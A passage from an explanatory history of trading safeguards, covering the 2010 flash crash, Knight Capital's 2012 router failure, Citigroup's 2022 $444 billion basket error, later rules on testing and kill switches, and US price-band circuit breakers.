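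| 12 | 1,800 | 3,906 | 6,370 | 12,626 | Just over 7 minutes |

Without resales, the program speeds up very little. With five resales, its sales roughly double and then level off at about 3,900 a minute. When the number of resales, *k*, is above about 10, 0.09 · (1 + k) is greater than one, so sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. In all three cases, investors want as many contracts as before.

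This calculation shows why trading among high-frequency firms mattered, but it can't show how much of the rise in volume the program caused, because real volume rose for several reasons that afternoon. If the firms' 27,000 contracts were about half of the volume in those fourteen seconds, the total was around 55,000. At nine percent of that total, the program would have had about 5,000 contracts to sell over the next minute, when bids remained for fewer than 1,050.

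CME's pre-trade checks could not catch this sale. The exchange rejected any E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts or at a price more than 12 points from the last trade, so it would have refused a single order for 75,000 contracts. But the average E-mini trade was for only six contracts, and the program split its sale into orders that broke neither limit. No limit applied to the running total. The SEC had described this weakness of order-by-order limits in its own example of a faulty program.

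According to the final report, the same company had sold on this scale before, using traders who entered some of the orders by hand and programs that also took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. This is the clearest sign that a missing human check contributed to the crash, although the market was also calmer during the earlier sale.

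Competition for speed does not explain why the company used the simpler program. A mutual fund company hedging its shares was not competing with anyone over microseconds. Thirteen minutes passed between its first sale and the lowest price, so a person watching the screen had time to notice the fall and stop the program, and rivals would have gained little from the delay. The company may have wanted to save work or to finish quickly in an unsettled market, which are common reasons for automating a task.

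### The five-second pause in Chicago

CME's Stop Logic, the system that paused the E-mini at 2:45:28, guards against chains of stop-loss orders. Suppose the price is 1,060 and investors have left stop-loss orders at every point below it. If there are few bids, the sale at 1,059 pushes the price to 1,058, which triggers the next sale, and so on. Stop Logic calculates where such a chain would end before it begins. In the E-mini, it paused trading if the chain would move the price more than six points in either direction.

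Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. The pause lasted five seconds during normal hours and ten at other times, and ended with a single-price auction like the one that opened the trading day. CME had developed the system for quiet trading at night, and the system had also stopped the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

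CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to supply new orders, and that these led to the recovery. CME was praising its own system, but the final report also considered the pause effective. By 2:45 the fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, with about 40,000 left, and it kept selling as prices rose. Prices therefore can't have recovered because the seller had finished. Buyers must have come back, and the timing suggests that the pause helped them do so. However, a single pause doesn't show how far the price would have fallen without it.

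Few people could have investigated the crash and made a decision in five seconds, so most of the new orders probably came from programs or from people already watching for a chance to buy. The pause is therefore better evidence for automatic circuit breakers than for human judgment.

CME also had little to lose by stopping trading. No other exchange listed the E-mini, so customers could not take their E-mini orders elsewhere, although they could trade similar products such as SPY.

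### Slow mode in New York

The New York Stock Exchange had a comparable defence, a slow mode that returned a share to the auction when its price moved past limits called liquidity replenishment points. The exchange switched some shares to manual trading that day, according to *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* in WatersTechnology.

But the same shares also traded on many other exchanges, which carried on at full speed. Rule 611 let them ignore New York's prices while a share was in slow mode. The effect on prices depended on whether sellers waited for New York or went elsewhere. Suppose buyers want 6,000 shares in New York and 4,000 elsewhere at about $60, when an order arrives to sell 5,000. If New York is in slow mode and the seller goes elsewhere, the first 4,000 shares use up the bids there and the last 1,000 sell for whatever anyone will pay. If the seller waits for New York's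 auction, the bids there can absorb the whole order, and more buyers may join.

Some people told the investigators that slow mode had driven orders to markets with too few buyers, while others thought it had attracted buyers who absorbed the selling. The preliminary report does not choose between these views. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

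CME Group made the case against slow mode with three shares that kept falling while its own futures rallied. Converted to New York time, its figures are:

| Share | Slow mode began | Lowest price | Time of the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |

Procter & Gamble and Accenture fit the argument, since both reached their lows within two minutes of entering slow mode. But 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the time CME gives for its slow mode, so that episode cannot have caused the low. CME also had a reason to direct attention to New York, because the investigators were already asking whether its futures had started the crash.

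Exchange-traded funds also weaken CME's argument. They suffered the worst collapses, but nearly all were listed on NYSE Arca, the group's fully electronic exchange, rather than on the trading floor, where slow mode applied. Slow mode may have harmed them indirectly by making it harder for market makers to trade a fund's underlying shares and so to judge the fund's value. The final report did not list slow mode among the main causes of the crash.

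The evidence for slow mode has a similar limit. Beunza and Millo's conclusion that the New York design was more resilient mainly concerns how trading held up at that exchange. A pause can protect customers of the exchange that uses it while leaving sellers elsewhere with fewer buyers. Comparing New York's prices with those of other exchanges cannot settle the dispute, because slow mode may have affected both.

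Shortly before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca. They used the "self-help" exception to the trading rules, which lets an exchange bypass another that repeatedly fails to respond within a second. The exception keeps customers' orders from getting stuck at a faulty exchange, but that afternoon it also cut some sellers off from the bids on NYSE Arca, the main exchange for exchange-traded funds.

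### Trading firms' own pauses

Many trading firms had their own automatic limits. According to the final report, their systems paused when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before going on. These were human checks in the strict sense, because a person had to decide whether the program would resume. Firms had kept them through five years of competing on speed. Such a pause does not slow a firm in ordinary trading, because it adds no delay until it triggers.

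The people who had to make the decision did not know whether the prices on their screens were real or came from faulty data. Some wondered whether their systems could handle the volume, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. They also had to consider whether the exchanges would cancel trades. A firm might buy 1,000 shares at $10 each, a few minutes after they had been worth $30, and sell them at $28 when the price recovered. If the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold shares it did not own. Nobody knew how far a price had to move for a trade to be cancelled until the exchanges chose 60% after the crash.

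Some firms responded by widening their spreads or offering to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few securities, because volume in many had grown almost tenfold. Firms that normally bought shares directly from small investors began sending those investors' orders to the exchanges, so even more sellers competed there for the remaining bids.

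Each of these decisions was reasonable for the firm that made it, because a market maker that keeps buying while it doubts its own data can quickly lose a great deal of money. But every withdrawal left fewer bids for everyone else, and in some securities only stub quotes remained. The final report concluded that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm but that many at once can cause a crisis. Firms still had human checks on the day of the crash, and using them probably made the second collapse worse.

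### Why the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip

The rules for halting the whole market dated from 1998 and were based on falls in the Dow. The first threshold was a fall of 10%, which the exchanges had set at 1,050 points for that quarter. The Dow's largest loss on 6 May was just under 1,000 points, or about 9.2%, which was about 50 points short of the threshold.

However, a further fall of 50 points would not have halted trading. After 2:30 pm, the threshold for a halt was a 20% fall rather than 10%, because the exchanges preferred to let trading late in the day continue to its normal close unless the fall was enormous.

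The circuit breaker was also unsuited to the second collapse because it tracked the Dow, not individual securities. Accenture was not in the Dow, and the index was already well into its recovery when the Vanguard fund traded at 15 cents. A lower threshold might have stopped the market at 2:45 and given everybody time to recover, but a rule based on an index could not have caught a single security that collapsed ten minutes later. Within weeks, the exchanges began introducing halts for individual shares to address this.

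### The dispute over causes

The official account centres on the fund company's sale. In this account, a program that ignored price sold a large volume of futures in an already nervous market, the futures fell, and traders spread the fall to shares. This explains the timing of the first collapse well. It explains less well why the sale had such a large effect, since according to the preliminary report, this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before.

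CME objected to the emphasis on one customer. In a statement reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. It considered the trade a legitimate hedge, entered in a normal way. That may be true, but volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb, because the same contract may change hands many times. A better comparison is with the combined net position of the short-term traders who normally stood between buyers and sellers, which never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. The company wanted to sell more than twelve times as many, so other investors had to buy nearly all of them, and would do so only at a price they found attractive.

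Kirilenko and colleagues used records that show which account made each E-mini trade. They identified the intermediaries by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, and divided them into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. They then tested whether the second-by-second relation between each group's positions and the price changed when prices collapsed. It changed for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

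High-frequency traders normally bought just before prices rose, as the model of sniping predicts, and they kept trading in the same pattern during the crash. This counts against the idea that their programs went wrong or suddenly changed strategy. They may still have made the fall worse, since a strategy that is harmless on an ordinary day may add to the pressure when everyone is selling. The study covers only futures, so it does not explain the collapse in the prices of Accenture shares and the exchange-traded funds. It is also not fully independent of the official account, because its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the final report relied partly on an early version of their analysis.

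Five years later, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini. His program placed large sell orders just above the market price and moved them away whenever buyers came close. Traders call this layering, a form of spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel). Other participants see a queue of sellers, expect the price to fall and lower their bids. The CFTC alleged that Sarao did this for more than two hours before the crash, with orders worth nearly $200 million.

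Sarao's orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders at the exchange, according to the criminal complaint, as quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading. In 2016 a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016).

The official investigation had missed this. According to *Trading abuses go unpunished* (Treasury & Risk, 2015), James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the crash as acting chief economist, said the investigators had CME's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because it was "not on their radar at all". The shortage of buyers before the fund company started selling, an important part of the official account, was therefore less well understood in 2010 than it seemed.

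But Sarao's orders were probably not the main cause of the crash. According to the complaint, his program stopped at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. He had also manipulated prices on other days without causing a crash. Even the complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, describes the imbalance as one cause among others. The case helps to explain why the market was fragile, but it explains much less of what happened in the following minutes or of the collapse in individual securities.

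Accounts that stress market fragmentation explain the second collapse better. A study by Madhavan, summarised by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that the exchange-traded funds that fell to stub quotes were those whose trading was unusually fragmented across venues. A fund may have enough buyers in total, but a single venue can run out of them when its links to other venues fail or when firms hesitate to trade across venues. That would explain how a Vanguard fund could trade at 15 cents while the shares it held were recovering.

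In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen apply a similar idea to the first collapse. They argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. As long as traders buy cheap futures in Chicago and sell SPY in New York, buyers in both markets absorb a large sale of futures. If those traders stop, buyers in the futures market have to absorb it alone. This could explain why the sale pushed futures down so far, even though the two markets together might have handled it.

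Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately, and half were limit orders, which wait for a price. This finding makes it hard to defend an earlier argument by Nanex, a data company, that the program only placed orders that waited for buyers. Placing only such orders would make the program less responsible for driving the price down.

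These explanations overlap more than the debate suggests. Most plausibly, the market was already nervous and had few buyers, Sarao made this somewhat worse, and a large seller then sold without regard to price. High-frequency traders could not hold what it sold, and the fall spread to New York, where firms withdrew and the links between exchanges failed. The evidence that the large sale triggered the crash is fairly strong, but how much each of the other factors contributed is still uncertain.

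### Checks applied alone and checks applied together

When firms pause individually, sellers can be left with too few buyers, whereas a market-wide pause stops the selling too. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at about $30, and investors send orders to sell 6,000. If one market maker stops to investigate, the other nine can still buy everything. If seven stop, the remaining three buy 3,000 shares and the other 3,000 go to the next bids in the order book, which may be stub quotes as low as a cent. If the exchange stops all trading, no shares sell at that price. During the halt, some sellers may change their minds and some market makers may return, and they can all trade in an auction when the market reopens.

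This reverses the incentives of firms A and B, which each gained business by dropping a check. On 6 May a trading firm that paused protected itself at other people's expense. A firm that stayed in the market faced more sellers, with fewer other firms to buy from them, and a greater risk that its trades would be cancelled. Each withdrawal therefore gave the remaining firms another reason to leave, as in a bank run. Competition would not lead firms to remove a check like this, and the danger was that too many would use it at once.

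An exchange can impose a check on everyone trading a product only if it controls all the trading in that product. CME controlled all trading in the E-mini, so its five-second pause applied to everyone. The New York exchange handled only part of the trading in the shares it listed, so sellers could avoid its slow mode by trading elsewhere. The exchange's operators later suggested market-wide circuit breakers, according to WatersTechnology. These would have protected investors and also kept the exchange from losing orders to rivals when it slowed trading.

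CME's five-second pause applied only to its own market. SPY and the shares in the index kept trading during the pause, and the worst prices in New York came after it. A pause covering both markets might have prevented some of those prices, but competing exchanges and two regulators would have had to agree to it, as the Brady task force had recognised in 1988.

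## 2012 to 2026: Knight Capital and later trading errors

During the flash crash, many trading firms' systems paused automatically, and a person decided what to do next. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, had no such pause on its main order router. On 1 August 2012 the router sent out unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Market Access Rule, which had been fully in force for eight months, required checks that could have stopped most of those orders.

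### How Knight's router failed

The best record of the failure is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

The router, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. For example, it might split an order to buy 1,000 shares into ten orders for 100 shares each. A router like this has to count the shares that have traded so that it stops sending orders once the customer's order is filled.

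An old router function called Power Peg once relied on such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step earlier in the router's sequence but did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg were switched on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers use the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange service for small investors' orders that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated the old function. An order flagged "yes" went to the new service if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server did not.

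Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

Between about 8:01 am on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

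After the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. While the orders continued, the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the flag now activated it there too, and the problem got worse.

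The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14, from a close of $3.50 the night before (Wagner 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

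### What an earlier stop would have saved

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million comes to about $10.2 million a minute.

| Knight stops the router after | Loss at an even rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | None |

The loss was uneven, however. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, compared the New York exchange's volume that morning with its average over the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third, and it peaked at 9:58 at about six times the average. Knight therefore probably lost much less than $10 million a minute at first, and a stop after five minutes would have saved more than the table shows. Volume is only a rough guide to losses, though.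 Part of the loss depended on the price Knight later got for its unwanted shares, which it had to sell to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

An automated limit could have acted much sooner than a person. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account for which Knight had set a limit of $2 million. The account's positions grew to $6.65 billion, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, it would have passed the limit in less than a second, and even at a hundredth of that rate, in less than a minute and a half. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its control on order prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders behind these trades.

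Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened, and the exchange contacted the firm within minutes. But Knight's monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when volume was high. The account holding the positions also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

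Traders at other firms were amazed that Knight hadn't used a kill switch. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Knight had an automatic shutdown that stopped some strategies in one of its trading groups when losses passed a limit, but it had not built one for the router.

Market makers have a particular reason to hesitate before they stop trading. In *Why Knight won't be the only one* (Cendrowski 2012), the finance professor Bernard Donefer points out that a high-frequency trader can stop for a while, but a market maker has to stay in the market. Knight also had customers such as Scottrade and Vanguard, whose orders it would have had to turn away. But market makers could withdraw after a major error, and Knight's clearly was one. The SEC blamed the delay on a lack of instructions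 to Knight's technology staff about when to disconnect a faulty system.

### Competition and the August deadline

Competition between the New York Stock Exchange and firms like Knight created the deadline. The exchange hoped that its new service would win back some of the trading it had lost to market makers, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). Knight needed new code so that its customers could take part from the first day. The SEC approved the service on 3 July, 29 days before it started.

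Trading rules were changing quickly throughout the market. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported 35 changes to the New York exchange's trading rules so far that year and 93 at Nasdaq. A decade earlier, the New York exchange had typically made about 30 a year. Christopher Nagy, who advised firms on trading systems, told Gandel, "We need to slow down the changes to give people time to test."

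Other evidence makes the deadline look less important. The exchange had published details of the service the previous October. Its officials said Knight had tested the service successfully and that they had told firms to begin with only a few stocks. The exchange had its own conduct to defend, but Knight's rivals faced the same deadline and apparently had no similar trouble. The deadline also can't explain why Knight left the old code in place in 2003 or failed to retest it in 2005.

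Nor does the race for speed explain most of the missing checks, because few of them would have delayed an order.

| Missing check | When it could have caught the error | Delay to each order |
|---|---|---|
| A retest of Power Peg | 2005 | None |
| A second technician's review | Late July 2012 | None |
| Someone assigned to read the error emails | From 8:01 am on 1 August | None |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Soon after 9:30 am | Probably very small |
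| A capital limit that blocks orders | Soon after 9:30 am | Probably very small |
| Instructions on when to disconnect | Within minutes of the open | None |

Knight tested orders before they reached the router. When it reviewed its compliance with the Market Access Rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and it never considered that the router itself might malfunction. The SEC did not find that Knight had left out the two automated tests to save time, though some brokers had done so for their customers before the rule.

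Competition determined when the error began to cost Knight money, and may have added to the workload that summer. Haste may explain why the technician missed a server or why nobody reviewed the work, but the SEC reported no evidence of this. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, so the firm as a whole had not abandoned them to keep pace with rivals.

Knight knew that software errors could be expensive. In October 2011 one of its desks used leftover test data to set real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In May 2012 it lost $35.4 million when Nasdaq's systems failed during Facebook's stock market debut, and its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, publicly criticised the exchange (The New York Times, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*,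 2012).

The case also differs from the example of firms A and B, in which removing a check pays because other people bear part of the damage. Some investors did trade at bad prices because of Knight's orders, but Knight itself bore an enormous loss. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that its shares fell by 75% in two days. Knight later took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO. A few minutes of a second technician's time would have been worth paying for even if Knight had cared only about its own profits, so complacency explains the missing check better than competition does.

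Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). This was less than 3% of what it had already lost on the trades.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Nobody approved the faulty orders at Knight, but at Citigroup's London trading business a person approved an error twice. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a customer's trade. The bank's order system could create the whole basket at once from either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

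The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not see the mistake. One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but that morning the price feed was unavailable and the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

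A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens to read them all. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, counts 65 hard blocks in the list, which are limits that a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The soft block on the basket's total value should have been the most useful warning, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the total.

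The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without reading them all. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates it by mistake | 349 | 444 |
| Hard blocks cancel part of it | 58 | 248 |
| The trading system rejects orders for closed markets or missing data | 7 | 7 |
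| Automatic controls suspend orders that have begun to trade | 242 | 163 |
| Other orders remain active until the trader cancels | 42 | 24.6 |
| Shares that Citigroup actually sells | Parts of 283 | 1.4 |

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. At 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, the trader looked at a separate risk screen and saw a large and growing bet against European shares. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake, and cancelled the rest at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million.

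The automatic controls stopped most of the basket, and the trader's choice of algorithm also helped limit how much Citigroup sold. The algorithm spread the sale over the rest of the day, so most of each order was still unsold when the trader cancelled. A program that sold as quickly as possible would have left much less time to cancel.

The trader missed the error at the approval stage but caught it during supervision, when the risk screen showed a figure that was obviously wrong. The approval steps required the trader to confirm something the trader already believed, and they hid the useful information among hundreds of lines. After an incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had said that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. This resembles the approval fatigue that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe among users of AI agents.

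Two Citigroup teams were also responsible for noticing such errors, but neither did so in time. The first was on leave and had handed its work to a desk that normally monitored customers' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders but did not pass them on. Meanwhile, its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

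Competition for speed explains little of this. The trader wanted to sell over a whole day, and a limit on the total value of a basket would hardly have delayed the sale. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London.

An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this order system. That month the PRA wrote to banks about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. It also repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls between 2018 and 2022.

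An earlier incident at Citigroup comes closer to a firm deliberately removing a check. In January 2021 the trading business asked its technology team to switch off tests in an order router because another system already ran them. A software bug then switched off three further controls, including one against duplicate orders. In May 2021 the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share, and it sent 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first, and Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the bug had disabled the control that would have sent one.

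The PRA does not explain why the business wanted to remove the duplicate tests. The tests may have slowed orders down, or someone may just have wanted a simpler system. Knight had made a similar mistake by relying on tests that came before its router, which could not catch errors the router made. For this reason, a second test at the router is not really a duplicate.

Within eleven days of its trading error in May 2022, Citigroup added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. It also restored a 5% limit on price movements, which it had loosened to 15% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed. Citigroup made these changes before regulators fined it a total of almost £62 million in 2024, which is some evidence that a firm will restore checks after a loss of its own. However, supervisors had already been pressing the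 bank for years. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it still allows a mistaken order for more than twice what Citigroup sold on the day of the error.

### Rules on testing and kill switches

After Knight's failure, some experts doubted that better testing could prevent such accidents. Ed Schlesinger, an engineering professor, told Cendrowski that a firm cannot know how its program will interact with thousands of others until the program is in use. Donefer wanted regulators to concentrate on limiting the damage. The limits of testing are a good argument for kill switches, but they do not excuse Knight, which could have found the fault by retesting Power Peg on its own.

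In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest off-exchange trading venues to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures to the SEC. It replaced voluntary guidelines introduced after the 1987 crash. It does not cover trading firms and brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Market Access Rule is still the main US requirement for trading firms and brokers, and it does not mention kill switches.

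European law is much more specific. Since January 2018 the technical standard RTS 6 has required firms that trade with algorithms to test them before use and after any material change. Each firm must have a kill switch that covers all its orders on every exchange, and its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU.

RTS 6 also requires trading systems to shut down a strategy after a set number of repeated runs and keep it off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. Like the trading firms' own pauses in the flash crash, this human check does not slow ordinary trading. A similar limit on Power Peg would have stopped Knight's router early on. But Citigroup's London business was already subject to these rules in 2022, so a detailed rule does not guarantee that a firm's controls work.

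The CFTC considered detailed rules for futures trading and then abandoned them. The flash crash and Knight's trading error prompted it to publish more than 120 questions for the industry in 2013, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation AT, would have prescribed types of risk control and made some trading firms register for the first time. Registered firms would have had to hand over their source code without a subpoena, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

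Trading firms objected strongly, and on 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. That December, the CFTC adopted a replacement consisting of three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must run pre-trade checks on all electronic orders, and must promptly report serious disruptions to the CFTC. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, describes this in *CFTC cancels and replaces proposed Regulation AT* as a substantial move away from direct federal oversight of trading firms.

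Checks at the exchange have the advantage of delaying everyone about equally, but an exchange can't see the original orders a firm receives from its customers, so it could not have known that Knight had already filled its 212 customer orders.

### Supervisors' findings in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm. Such firms compete on speed more than most, so this is good evidence that automated checks can survive competition when a rule requires them. It can't show what the firms would do without the rule.

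The weaknesses were mostly in procedures, testing and oversight rather than in the checks themselves. Thirteen years after Knight failed to install new code on one of its servers, some firms still had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms. Some tested against too few market conditions, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well enough to challenge traders. More careful firms tried out new algorithms with small pilot trades. Knight had also installed its code in stages, but the new service did not start until 1 August, so installing it in stages could hardly have revealed the fault.

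The FCA relied partly on the firms' own assessments, and its published findings do not cover kill switches. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to make improvements.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) organised a review of pre-trade checks in the EU after the 2022 crash that followed Citigroup's error, and it reached a similar conclusion. Most firms had the checks, but their practices differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

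In February 2026 ESMA published guidance based on the review, its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it addresses several of the problems at Citigroup. Under the briefing, a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get around a limit by splitting an order. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step to continue, such as re-entering the order's details, and that repeated warnings should also alert monitoring staff. Re-entering the details might have exposed the mix-up of fields at Citigroup, although the trader could have made the same mistake again.

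ESMA also warns that changes too small to trigger a new test can add up. A firm may adjust an algorithm many times, or retrain one that uses machine learning, until it behaves quite differently from the version the firm tested. ESMA says firms should watch for this and consider a new test after retraining.

Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out. ESMA still considers this trading algorithmic if a computer has chosen an order's price, size or timing, so the firm must test the algorithm and run the automated checks even when a person approves every order.

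## 2010 to 2026: did circuit breakers in stock markets work?

The controls that failed at Knight and Citigroup each belonged to one firm. Since 2010, US exchanges have also had rules that halt trading in a share everywhere at once when its price moves too far, whatever the cause. When New York went into slow mode on 6 May 2010, sellers could go to exchanges that were still running at full speed. A halt that applies everywhere prevents this, and it also removes the competitive reason for dropping the check, because no exchange can attract orders by continuing to trade during a halt.

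A circuit breaker should stop a fall in which selling leads to more selling, but not one that bad news justifies. Prices after the halt should be more accurate than they would have been without it. The circuit breaker also should not move the fall to another market or to the minutes before the halt, when traders who expect it may rush to sell.

### A price band for each share

The first version began in June 2010, within weeks of the flash crash. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, all exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the pause began only after a trade had taken place beyond the threshold. A single mistaken trade could therefore halt trading in a share, and the pause came too late to prevent that trade.

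The limit up–limit down system, which replaced this rule in stages from April 2013, prevents such trades. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it. The band is 5%, 10% or 20% on either side, or wider for very cheap shares.

Suppose a share has averaged $40 and its 5% band runs from $38 to $42. Buyers are bidding for 10,000 shares at prices between $38 and $40 when a faulty program sends an order to sell 50,000 at any price. The first 10,000 trade. The other 40,000 can't trade below $38, so they stay on offer at that price, and a 15-second limit state begins. If buyers take the whole offer within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange that lists the share then reopens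 trading with an auction.

A band like this would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture. It is much less effective against a slower fall, because the band moves down with the price. If a share loses a steady 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above its current price, so the share never reaches the edge of a 5% band, even after losing 20% in twenty minutes.

### Thresholds for the whole market

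A separate rule applies when the whole market falls. The old version, based on the Dow, did not halt trading during the flash crash, and the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020).

Since April 2013 the rule has been based on the S&P 500, with thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, trading in all shares and share options would stop for 15 minutes if it fell to 4,650 the next day, for another 15 minutes at 4,350, and for the rest of the day at 4,000. From 3:25 pm only the 20% threshold applies.

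### 24 August 2015

The price bands had their first serious test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling at the open. Within 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies had fallen at least 10% below their previous close, according to an SEC summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index never fell by 7%, so there was no market-wide halt.

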